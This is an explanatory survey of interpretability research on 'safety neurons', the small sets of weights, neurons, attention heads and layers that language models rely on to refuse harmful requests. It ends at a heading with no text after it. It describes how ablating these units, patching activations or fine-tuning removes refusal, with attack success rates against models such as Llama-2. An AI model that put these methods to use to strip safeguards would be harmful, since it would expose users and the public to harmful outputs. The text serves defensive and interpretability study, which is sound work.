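# Safety neurons: the small sets of units behind refusal in language models

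## What are safety neurons, and what did the first studies find?

Safety neurons are small groups of units inside a large language model that the model seems to depend on to refuse harmful requests. Researchers began publishing on them in 2024, and they use the word "neuron" for different things. Some mean a single weight, and others mean one element of a network's intermediate layer. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a whole row or column of a weight matrix. "Safety unit" covers all of these, as well as larger parts such as attention heads and layers.

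### Background

A language model starts as a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers then align it, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example conversations, some of which contain refusals. In preference learning, they adjust the model to make the better of two answers more likely, either by using a separate reward model that scores answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or by training directly on the pairs (direct preference optimization, DPO). Developers don't choose which parts of the network will produce the new behaviour.

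The network is a transformer, a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer then processes each token separately, expanding its vector into a longer list of numbers, each of which is the activation of one MLP neuron. The MLP multiplies each neuron's fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Much of the early work used Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, 352,256 MLP neurons and nearly seven billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

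Researchers use two kinds of experiment to find out what a part of a network does. In ablation, they switch the part off and see which behaviour gets worse. In activation patching, they copy activations from one model or run into another and see which behaviour transfers. They usually measure refusal by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Utility is the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

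By the end of 2023, several groups had found that further fine-tuning can weaken an aligned model's refusals, even when the new data are harmless. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They guessed that refusal might depend on very few of the model's weights.

### Scoring weights for safety

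The Princeton-led group studied the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat, the aligned form of Llama-2. They built one set of texts that shows refusal and another that shows ordinary competence. For the first, they gave the 7B model 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard list, and collected its refusals. For the second, they took general instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset and filtered out anything related to safety. They then scored every weight separately on each set, using methods from research on pruning, which looks for weights that can be deleted to make a model smaller.

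The SNIP score multiplies a weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight and drops the sign:

score = | w × ∂L/∂w |

Here the loss L is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the recorded response, so a low loss on the safety set means that the model is likely to refuse. The product of the weight and its gradient estimates, to first order, how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.1, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.005. The score is an absolute value, so a weight with a high score may make refusal either more or less likely.

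The Wanda score is calculated without a gradient, by multiplying the size of a weight by the size of the input that reaches it, measured over all tokens of the recorded responses. A large weight scores low if its input is nearly always close to zero, because it then changes little in the layer's output. Wanda estimates a weight's effect on the layer's immediate output, while SNIP estimates its effect on the final answer. Wei and colleagues call the individual weights that they score "neurons", though most other authors would not.

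Both scores rate weights one at a time, so they would miss a behaviour that depends on small contributions from thousands of weights adding up in one direction. The group's own method, ActSVD, looks for such directions. It runs the safety responses through the model, collects the outputs of a weight matrix, and uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of that output. Each direction corresponds to one simple component of the matrix, which the paper calls a "rank"; a typical matrix in the 7B model has 4,096 of them. Removing a rank removes the matrix's output along that direction and slightly changes nearly every weight.

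### Why utility has to come out first

Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores, the obvious next step, goes wrong for a reason that can be shown with an example of ten imaginary weights.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Utility score | 95 | 85 | 10 | 20 | 75 | 65 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 5 |

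Suppose the top four weights for safety are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the top four for utility are 1, 2, 5 and 6. Suppose also that weights 1 and 2 help the model form grammatical sentences. They score high on refusals because a refusal is a sentence, and without them the model can neither refuse nor do anything else. Removing the top utility weights from the safety list leaves 3 and 4 as the only candidates for weights specific to safety. For ranks, the group did the equivalent by keeping only the part of the safety directions that lies at right angles to the important utility directions.

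This step matters because of how the study counts successful attacks. A response counts as a success if it lacks the usual refusal phrases, so a model that produces gibberish has a high attack success rate (ASR). The ASR is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of utility, for which the study used average accuracy on six standard question-answering and reasoning tasks.

### What removal did to Llama-2-chat

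The intact 7B model refused practically every plain request in the test and had an accuracy of 0.58. When the researchers removed the top-scoring safety weights without any subtraction, the model stopped refusing, but it also stopped working, as its accuracy fell to about 0.35. Blind guessing would average about 0.375, because three of the six tasks offer two options and three normally offer four. Removing only the most important safety rank of each matrix lowered accuracy nearly as much, to 0.38.

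With the subtraction, however, removing 2.4% of the weights raised ASR on plain requests to 0.92 and left accuracy at 0.51. Removing ranks, always fewer than 100 of the 4,096 (about 2.5%), raised ASR to 0.71 with accuracy still at 0.58. The paper summarizes these results as showing that under 3% of weights, or 2.5% of ranks, account for the model's safety, and that ASR rises from zero to over 90% while utility stays largely intact.

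That summary is fair but slightly generous. On the 7B model, no listed removal produced a high ASR on plain requests while preserving accuracy. The fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51 removes about a third of the model's margin over guessing. The 13B model behaved similarly. Removing 1.7% of its weights raised ASR to 0.96 but left accuracy at 0.54, compared with 0.60 after lighter removals. Rank removals that kept its accuracy above 0.6 raised ASR on plain requests to only between 0.30 and 0.41. Some weights therefore matter far more to refusal than to everything else, but the separation is incomplete. A "sparse" set of weights can also still be large, since 2.4% of the 7B model's weights is more than 150 million numbers.

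The models' fragility showed most clearly under adversarial attack. The group tested them with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters optimised to make models comply, and with a looser sampling procedure that gives a model five chances to comply. The suffixes came from attacks on 7B models and never worked against the intact 13B model. After the group removed less than 1% of the 13B model's weights, the suffixes worked on 82% to 92% of requests. The model still refused most plain requests, so an ordinary test can miss a large loss of resistance.

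A comparison with probing supports the case for careful subtraction. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. About half of the classifiers had an accuracy above 0.95. But at any given level of utility, switching off the heads with the most accurate classifiers reduced refusal less than removing the subtracted weights did. Information about harm is available nearly everywhere in the network, so its presence in a head is poor evidence that refusal depends on that head. Safety and utility overlapped least in the MLP layers; in the attention layers, the same weights tended to score high on both.

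The study's set-up has some limits. The 100 test requests came from the same AdvBench list as the 420 used to locate the safety weights. Both models belong to one family and had the same style of safety training, which the researchers attributed to the shortage of strongly aligned open models at the time. They also found that freezing the safety weights during fine-tuning gave little protection, while pruning the weights least relevant to safety made the 7B model slightly harder to attack.

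### Restoring safety by copying activations

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University trained models for safety themselves so that they could compare each model before and after, rather than removing safety from a finished chat model. They gave the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, then trained each with DPO on pairs of more and less harmful answers. They use "neuron" in the usual sense of an MLP neuron.

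The comparison only makes sense if a neuron means the same thing in both models. The group therefore used a lightweight training method called (IA)³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and only learns a scaling factor for each activation. Each neuron's output vector stays fixed, and training changes only how strongly the neuron contributes.

To find the neurons that changed, they let the model from before safety training answer a set of prompts, ran both models over the resulting text, and recorded every neuron's activation at every token of the answer. A neuron's change score is the root mean square of the difference:

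change score = √( average over tokens of (activation before − activation after)² )

If a neuron's activation differs by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 on three tokens, its score is about 0.22. Most neurons' activations hardly differed, and in Llama-2 fewer than 900 neurons scored above 0.1.

A large change is only a correlation, so Chen and colleagues used patching to test for causation. Standard activation patching measures the effect on only the next token, which is not enough to judge refusal because a model may open politely and then comply. They therefore patch at every step of the answer, which they call dynamic activation patching. At each step, they run the safety-trained model on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons. They then run the other model on the same text, overwriting only those neurons with the stored values. They add the patched model's next token to the text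 and repeat the process until the answer is complete.

They measured safety with a cost score rather than ASR. A separate model rates each answer, and lower scores are safer. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with GPT-4's (a correlation of −0.77, negative because GPT-4 gave safer answers higher marks). They patched the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores, which make up 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. This had a large effect on the cost scores for BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions.

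| Model | Before safety training | Before, with 20,000 neurons patched | After safety training | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma-7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

The paper's main result is that the patched models recover over 90% of the safety performance of the fully trained ones. This holds for all three models when measured by the ratio of the two cost scores. The last column shows a stricter measure, the share of the improvement from safety training that patching restored, and on this Gemma falls below 90%. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, that share is 71% to 82%. When the patch was applied to the base model, which had not even had supervised fine-tuning, it closed around two thirds of the gap on BeaverTails. These are still large effects for so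 few neurons, and patching barely affected the models' ability to predict ordinary text.

Random neurons, with the same number drawn from each layer, had no effect. The benefit also shrank quickly as the researchers moved in blocks of 20,000 down the ranking of neurons by change in activation, so the size of the change mattered. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the resulting sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

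The experimental setup guarantees part of this result. Since (IA)³ acted only on the MLP layers, safety training could not change the attention weights, and patching every MLP neuron would have restored the trained behaviour however refusal works. The informative finding is that patching only 3% to 6% of these neurons restores most of it. The experiment cannot show whether the same holds for a model whose developers trained all its weights, as is common for commercial models, and the group lists this among its limitations.

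The neurons' function is also unclear. Researchers can read a neuron's output vector as a list of tokens it makes more likely. For the top safety neurons in Llama-2, those lists contain food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing about harm or refusal. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025 under a new title, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, with the same central figures of about 5% of neurons and over 90% of safety performance.

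### Shared neurons and the alignment tax

Developers have long noticed that safety training tends to make a model less helpful, an effect they call the alignment tax. To look for its source, Chen and colleagues trained models on seven preference datasets (two for safety, two for helpfulness, and three for reasoning and information extraction) and ranked the neurons by change score each time. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the safety and helpfulness rankings were very similar to each other and much less similar to the rankings for the other skills.

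About 15,000 neurons were in both the safety and helpfulness sets, and the group patched their activations in both directions. Copying activations from a helpfulness-trained Llama-2 into the safety-trained one raised its helpfulness rating by 9.3 points and its cost score by 9.7, making it more helpful but less safe. The reverse patch lowered the cost score by 12.9 and helpfulness by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma changed in the same directions. On this account, the two kinds of training conflict because they require different activations from the same neurons.

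The patching results show that this is more than a coincidence in the rankings, though the trade-off is uneven. In Mistral, the reverse patch improved the cost score by 11.9 points and lowered the helpfulness score by only 1.1. The two scores come from different models with different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. But the loss of helpfulness varies so much with the direction of the patch that it does not look like a fixed consequence of making a model safer. The group also showed that the activations of safety neurons can help predict an unsafe answer before the model writes it.

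### Removal and restoration are different evidence

Removing units and restoring activations support different claims. When Wei and colleagues remove units from a chat model, it loses its safety behavior. This shows that refusal, as the model normally produces it, needs the deleted weights, but not that those weights produce the refusal themselves. Chen and colleagues patch activations from a safety-trained model into a less safe one, and find that the activations of certain neurons are nearly enough to make it behave like the safe model. But at each token those activations come from a complete run of the safety-trained model, which has already processed the request with all its layers. The 20,000 neurons may therefore carry the result of a computation done elsewhere in the network.

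The similar percentages also don't mean that the two studies found the same units. One study counts single weights scattered across attention and MLP layers, while the other counts whole MLP neurons, each with thousands of weights. The studies also used different training, harmful requests and measures of safety. A later comparison of four localisation methods, *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), found only low to moderate overlap between the regions identified from different datasets.

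## Do different methods find the same units, and are those units the mechanism of refusal?

Wei and colleagues looked for safety units among single weights, and Chen and colleagues looked only inside the MLP layers. Of two groups that presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, one scored neurons in every kind of layer and the other scored whole attention heads. Both found that refusal depends on very few units, most or all of them in attention.

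### Scoring neurons in every layer

Zhao and colleagues, whose neurons are rows or columns of weight matrices, score each one on a single harmful query by comparing a layer's output h with and without it:

importance = ‖ h without the neuron − h ‖

The bars stand for the length of the difference, so a neuron scores high if switching it off changes the output a lot. A neuron counts as a safety neuron only if it scores above a fixed threshold on every harmful query in the collection. With a threshold of 1, a neuron that scores 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1 on three queries qualifies, while one that scores 9, 8 and 0.5 does not. The method needs only the queries, not recorded refusals.

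This definition doesn't compare harmful queries with harmless ones, so a neuron that the model needs for all text would also meet it. The case for calling these *safety* neurons therefore depends on what happens when the researchers switch them off. *Tripwire* (2026) raises a similar concern about methods that pick neurons with a trained classifier, because a neuron they pick may only be correlated with harmful requests, or may be important to everything the model does.

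Zhao and colleagues switched off about 0.5% of neurons in three chat models and compared the effect with switching off the same number of random neurons. The ASR below is the average percentage over three sets of harmful requests, and accuracy is the average over a knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | ASR: intact | ASR: random neurons off | ASR: safety neurons off | Accuracy: intact | Accuracy: safety neurons off |
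|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 4.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 19.0 | 21.9 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.6 | 86.5 | 51.4 | 50.3 |

The attack success rate (ASR) comes from keyword matching, as in Wei and colleagues' study, but accuracy fell by at most three points, so the models were clearly not just producing gibberish. Refusal also disappeared abruptly. In Llama2-7B-Chat, ASR jumped when about 0.3% of neurons were deactivated, and the safety mechanism was gone by 0.4%.

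In that model, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention, although attention has fewer than half as many weights as the MLPs. The safety neurons in the early layers mattered most. Switching off only those in the first 10 of the 32 layers removed nearly all refusal, whereas switching them off from the last layer backwards had no comparable effect until nearly all were off. The 77% figure may depend on how the group measures importance. To save time, it estimates an attention neuron's importance from the change in the attention pattern, and an MLP neuron's from the change in the layer's output. These quantities may not be on the same scale, which could affect how many neurons of each kind pass the threshold.

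The result also depends on the language of the queries. When the group repeated the search in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, the sets for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. For models that also take images, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that a few neurons account for safety on text but that no similarly small set does for images. A set of safety neurons is therefore at least partly specific to the kind of input used to find it.

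### Scoring attention heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, measured how much each attention head affects the model's output on a harmful request. Their score, called Ships, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's token probabilities with the head (p) and without it (q):

Ships = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose a model begins its response with a refusal with probability 0.9 and with compliance otherwise. If removing one head lowers the probability of refusal to 0.4, the score is about 0.55, while removing another that lowers it only to 0.85 gives a score of about 0.01. The score is a divergence, so it is positive for any change, including one that makes refusal more likely. The group argues that refusals are so alike that a departure from the usual distribution probably leads towards compliance.

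For each request, the researchers disabled the head with the highest score. Average ASR rose from 0.04 to 0.64 on Llama-2-7b-chat, and from 0.27 to 0.55 on Vicuna-7b, another chat model built on Llama-2. They report that this changed 0.006% of the model's parameters. A whole head holds about 0.03%, so they seem to count only the weights they altered. Since the top head could differ between requests, they also developed a version of Ships that scores heads over a whole set of requests. Disabling the head it ranked highest in Llama-2-7b-chat raised ASR by about 0.6, and disabling the top three raised it by about 0.7. With more than three disabled, ASR fell because the model started to write nonsense, which Zhou and colleagues count as a failed attack.

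The results depended heavily on how the researchers disabled a head. In the results above, a disabled head could no longer single out particular tokens, but it still passed on an average of all of them. When the researchers instead silenced a head's output and ranked the heads again, the new top ten shared almost no heads with the old. Silencing the highest-ranked heads across a whole set of requests changed ASR by no more than 0.03.

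Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract information about harm from the request, and that redundancy in the network can hide a silenced head's importance. A less favourable reading is that refusal does not need the output of any single head, since silencing even the top-ranked heads does so little. A head that passes on a blurred average may then break refusal by giving later layers misleading input. If so, the experiment has found a point where interference disrupts refusal, but not necessarily a part that produces it.

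### Which disagreements are real?

| Study | Unit | Share | Location | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weight, or rank of a matrix | Under 3% of weights, or about 2.5% of ranks | Attention and MLP; most separable from utility in the MLP | Llama-2-chat 7B, 13B |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neuron | 3% to 6% of MLP neurons | MLP (nowhere else searched) | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B |
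| Zhao and colleagues | Row or column of a matrix | About 0.5% of neurons | 77% in attention; early layers | Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| Zhou and colleagues | Attention head | One head of 1,024 | Attention (nowhere else searched) | Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b |

The shares can't be ranked, because each is a fraction of a different total. Study design also determined two of the four locations, since Chen and colleagues examined only MLP neurons and Zhou and colleagues examined only attention heads.

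The conflict between attention and MLP is harder to explain. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, scored the rows of all the attention and MLP matrices, much as Zhao and colleagues did, and got nearly the opposite result. In Llama-3.1-8B, 78% of the top rows found by one of their methods were in the MLPs and only about 15% were in attention. Part of the gap may arise because the two studies used different models and looked for different effects. Zhao and colleagues wanted neurons whose removal stops a model refusing, while Eswar and colleagues wanted rows whose removal makes it refuse more.

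A third study, *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), varied the type of unit while keeping the model and the question fixed. Its method learns an on/off switch for every unit by gradient descent, while penalising overlap between the units that carry refusal and the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 0.32% of neurons and no heads raised ASR from 0.8% to 96.1%. Removing 3% of heads and 0.8% of neurons together raised it to 96.9%. Removing nearly 9% of heads alone raised it to only 60% and reduced accuracy on the knowledge test more. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend more on neurons than on whole heads, but where it appears to reside also depends on which units the researchers allow the method to choose.

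### The refusal direction

None of this explains what the units do, which *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* lists as an open problem. The most useful clue comes from work that ignores individual units. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each model's residual stream that controls refusal. Erasing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers usually estimate such a direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on prompts the model should refuse.

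A single direction and thousands of safety neurons can both be right, because everything that the layers add to the residual stream adds up. An MLP neuron's contribution to refusal is the projection of what it adds onto the refusal direction:

contribution = activation × (output vector · refusal direction)

If a residual stream had only three dimensions and the refusal direction were (0.6, 0.8, 0), a neuron with output vector (1, 2, 5) and activation 0.5 would contribute 0.5 × (0.6 + 1.6) = 1.1 along that direction. A neuron with output vector (4, −3, 1) would contribute nothing at any activation, because 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Many neurons and heads can each contribute a little, and the projection onto the refusal direction measures only their total.

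Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used this projection to pick out safety neurons and "refusal heads" in six chat models. By comparing pairs of prompts that differ only in the word that makes a request harmful, they also found "detection heads", which attend more strongly to that word and are mostly in early and middle layers. An MLP processes each token separately, so some attention head has to carry information about the harmful word to the position where the answer begins. This could reconcile the locations in the table, with early attention layers detecting harm and later MLP neurons strengthening the signal that leads to refusal.

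The evidence for this sequence is decent but partial. Removing detection heads or safety neurons sharply reduced the refusal heads' contribution, while removing random units hardly changed it. The group then copied only the detection heads' output from a harmless prompt into the run on the matching harmful prompt. In five models, this closed 20% to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and copying in the other direction closed 39% to 71%. In Llama-3 the figures were 0.7% and 18%, so most of the signal in that model must travel another way. In the other five, the detection heads carry only part of the signal. The group also derived its refusal direction from the models' answers rather than from prompts, so the direction may partly reflect the wording of refusals.

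### More than one direction

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned harm, such as hate speech or help with crime, and others concerned requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated), and directions for harmful requests resembled each other more than they resembled the rest.

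Adding any of these directions had almost the same effect, however. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, at a similar rate, and mainly the style of the refusal changed, for example from a legal warning to a confused "I don't understand". But on a mixed set of refused prompts, erasing the direction for one kind of refusal usually turned fewer than a quarter of the refusals into answers, while erasing a direction estimated from all 11 kinds together turned 70% to 87%. Joad and colleagues infer that the kinds of refusal share a common core and add features of their own. This weakens the claim of a single direction for refusal in general more than it weakens the original claim, which was about harmful requests.

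Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews work from 2025 that found a direction for harmfulness distinct from the one for refusal. Under some jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused. Units that represent harm and units that trigger refusal could then both look like safety units, and losing either could stop a refusal.

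### What alignment training adds

Part of the refusal mechanism seems to exist before a model learns to refuse. Zhou and colleagues replaced an aligned model's attention weights with those of its base model, and the model remained nearly as safe, so the attention that refusal relies on must come largely from pretraining. The units that refusal needs can therefore differ from the units that alignment training changes.

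Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared base and chat versions of eight Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Switching these neurons off cut refusals by more than half in six of the eight chat models, and by over a third in the other two. The base models also had neurons that distinguished the prompts, but changing these neurons' activations mostly altered the content of the text, and amplifying them did not produce refusals. The group concludes that base models can already tell harmful from harmless requests, and that alignment training makes this ability control refusal.

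The neurons lie in roughly the last tenth of the layers in both base and chat models, according to detailed maps of two small models. This match in layers does not establish that individual neurons kept their role, so I would state the claim a little more narrowly than the paper does.

Most of the base models also refused too rarely for a drop to show. But the largest one's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 35% to 21% when the group switched off the neurons, so the gate may already be partly in place in some base models.

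### Necessary, sufficient and unique

A set of units is necessary for refusal if the model can't refuse without it, and sufficient if changing that set alone produces refusal. It is unique if no other set would pass the same test. Deletion can test necessity and patching can test sufficiency, but neither establishes uniqueness. For example, if early heads detect harm and later neurons respond by triggering refusal, the model needs both to refuse, so two teams could find necessary sets that share no units.

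Tests of necessity and sufficiency can also pick out different sets within one study. The set that Yu and colleagues had to remove from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contained 3% of the heads and 0.8% of the neurons. The set that gave an attack success rate of zero when they switched off everything else contained 0.3% of the heads and 1.4% of the neurons. The second result is weak evidence of sufficiency, because the attack success rate could also be zero if a network with so little left produced only nonsense.

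Eswar and colleagues tested uniqueness more directly in an audit published in July 2026. Whereas most studies make models refuse less, they made four chat models refuse more by zeroing rows that promote compliance. They chose the rows with two standard attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a score for the output back through the network, layer by layer, while integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. With each method, they looked for rows that favour a compliant opening over a refusal, and do so more strongly on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones.

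On Llama-3.1-8B, rows from either method raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 0.82 and 0.95, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. But the two methods chose largely different rows. Across all four models, only about 6% to 11% of the rows in each method's top 1% were also in the other's (3% to 6% of the two sets combined).

Editing random rows did not work as well, even when the researchers took the same number from each layer. Editing the chosen rows gave refusal rates of 0.93 for crime and 0.77 for medical requests, compared with 0.26 and 0.003 for random rows. So it matters which rows are edited, though the group ran this control on only one model and with one of the two methods. The edits also raised refusals on borderline but harmless prompts from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and the edits for medical and legal requests severely damaged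 the model's general abilities.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, with many small sets of rows each sufficient to install it. They did not test whether any of these sets is necessary. Their result also concerns rows that hold refusal back, so it doesn't prove that the units that normally produce refusal are equally interchangeable. But it does rule out the common inference that a few units must be the mechanism of refusal because changing them changes refusal. The same caution applies to a 2026 report that a single neuron can be enough to bypass refusal.

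Finding the same units repeatedly doesn't show that they are the mechanism of refusal either. Ranking rows by average activation gave almost the same order whichever calibration texts the group used, but zeroing the top rows from such a ranking *lowered* refusal of hateful requests from 0.49 to 0.12. The close agreement between Chen and colleagues' training runs suggests that their method is stable, but other neurons might still have had the same effect.

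## Does their sparsity explain why fine-tuning undoes refusal, and does freezing them prevent it?

Wei and colleagues suggest that sparsity explains why so little fine-tuning can undo refusal. If refusal depends on a few percent of a model's weights, an update that changes those weights can remove it, while the model's ordinary abilities survive because they depend on the rest. They also propose using sparsity to measure how brittle a model's alignment is.

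However, if the safety units contain only a small share of the model's weights, it is unclear why fine-tuning on, say, school mathematics would change them. Either such training changes them for some reason besides their sparsity, or it can end refusal without changing them.

### Overwriting the units or going round them

Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning overwrites safety neurons by accident. They ran their neuron search on Wikipedia text to find what they call foundation neurons, which a model uses for all kinds of queries. Fine-tuning on almost any task adjusts foundation neurons, some of which are also safety neurons. In their tests, fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised the attack success rate from 0% to 41% in Llama2-7B-Chat and from 36% to 79% in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

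The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues define safety neurons without a comparison with harmless text, so some overlap follows from the definition alone. They also say that too few safety neurons lie outside the overlap for their defence, RSN-Tune, to work fully. Yet switching off the safety neurons lowered accuracy by at most three points, which is odd if many of them are used for every query.

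Fine-tuning may instead build a new route from request to answer that bypasses the safety units. Wei and colleagues lean towards this explanation, which they take from earlier research, and add that a sparse mechanism should be easy to bypass.

Freezing can distinguish between the two versions. Freezing a weight means excluding it from training so that its value can't change. If fine-tuning ends refusal by overwriting safety units, a model with those units frozen should keep refusing however much data it trains on. If fine-tuning can end refusal without changing those units, freezing them should at most delay the loss, and the changes that end refusal should appear in the weights that were still trainable.

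### Freezing individual weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset. In each run they froze a different share of the weights, starting with those they ranked highest for safety. The table gives the ASR on plain harmful requests after fine-tuning.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
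| 10% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 29% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing 67% of the weights more than halved ASR after fine-tuning on 10 examples, but after 100 examples it lowered ASR only from 0.94 to 0.89. Freezing 10% made practically no difference even with 10 examples, which is stronger evidence against the idea that fine-tuning undoes refusal by overwriting safety weights. The group had found its safety-specific weights among roughly the top 5% by safety score, so freezing 10% should have covered most of them. The protection from freezing 67% may have little to do with safety weights, because a model with only a third of its weights trainable has less room to change.

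A defender of the overwriting explanation could still object that freezing a weight does not guarantee the same calculation, because its input comes from earlier layers that may change. This can happen easily when only scattered weights are frozen, and less easily when whole layers are.

### Safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for a continuous band of layers that distinguishes malicious questions from normal ones. They gave four small chat models pairs of questions, either two normal ones or one normal and one malicious, and measured how similar the model's internal vectors for the two questions were at every layer. In the middle layers, the vectors were clearly less similar for the mixed pairs than for the normal pairs. Base models showed no comparable gap, so the group attributes it to alignment training.

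The gap shows only roughly where the band lies. To find its edges, the researchers used a side effect of safety training: aligned models sometimes refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, because they contain an alarming word. The researchers multiplied the weights of a candidate band by a factor above one and counted these mistaken refusals. Adding a layer that mattered for safety raised the count, while adding an irrelevant layer diluted the effect. The resulting bands cover five to nine layers.

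Their defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), sets the gradients of these layers to zero during fine-tuning and trains the rest normally. Li and colleagues report that models trained with SPPFT on ordinary instruction data or backdoor data (examples that teach a model to misbehave when a trigger appears) produced much less harmful output than fully fine-tuned models. The SPPFT models performed similarly on the new task and needed less computation to train.

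### The damage after harmful fine-tuning

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether a defender can protect a region that matters for refusal. They fine-tuned six chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5 to 100 harmful examples. They counted an answer as a refusal only if it was fluent and contained a recognisable refusal phrase. By this measure, the models refused at least 91% of AdvBench requests before fine-tuning and at most 6% after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

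The group first checked whether the damaged model still contained information about harm. They trained a linear classifier on the intact model's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the damaged model. Its score was the probability of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across all six models the score was between 0.75 and 0.995, usually better than a classifier that used only the words of the prompts (about 0.84).

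Alignment training accounts for little of this. Newly trained classifiers scored 0.91 to 0.94 in three base models, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 in their aligned versions. That fits Herring and colleagues' finding that base models already distinguish harmful requests. It is also compatible with the absence of a gap in Li and colleagues' base models, because measuring the similarity between whole vectors can miss a difference that lies along only a few directions.

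Fine-tuning preserved the ranking of the prompts better than their scores. Suppose the classifier calls a prompt harmful if it scores above 0, and harmful prompts score about 2 and harmless ones about −2. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the harmful prompts still rank higher, but the classifier now calls every prompt harmless. Something like this happened in the damaged models. With its original threshold, the classifier was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of 72 measurements, where guessing would be right half the time.

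Next, the researchers used patching to find where refusal could be recovered. They replaced the damaged model's entire residual stream at one layer with the intact model's, for the prompt and every token of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose 32 layers they number from 0, patching at layer 12 restored almost nothing, patching at layer 15 raised refusal to 77–91%, and patching at layer 18 restored practically all of it. The recovery depth, meaning the first layer that restores at least half of the possible refusals, was between about half and four fifths of the way through the network in the six models.

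Fine-tuning had also changed the layers above 15, but they still produced a refusal when they received the intact model's state, so the changes to those layers alone weren't enough to end refusal. In Llama, patching in a state from a harmless prompt never raised refusal above 10%, so the content of the patch mattered too.

### Freezing up to the recovery depth

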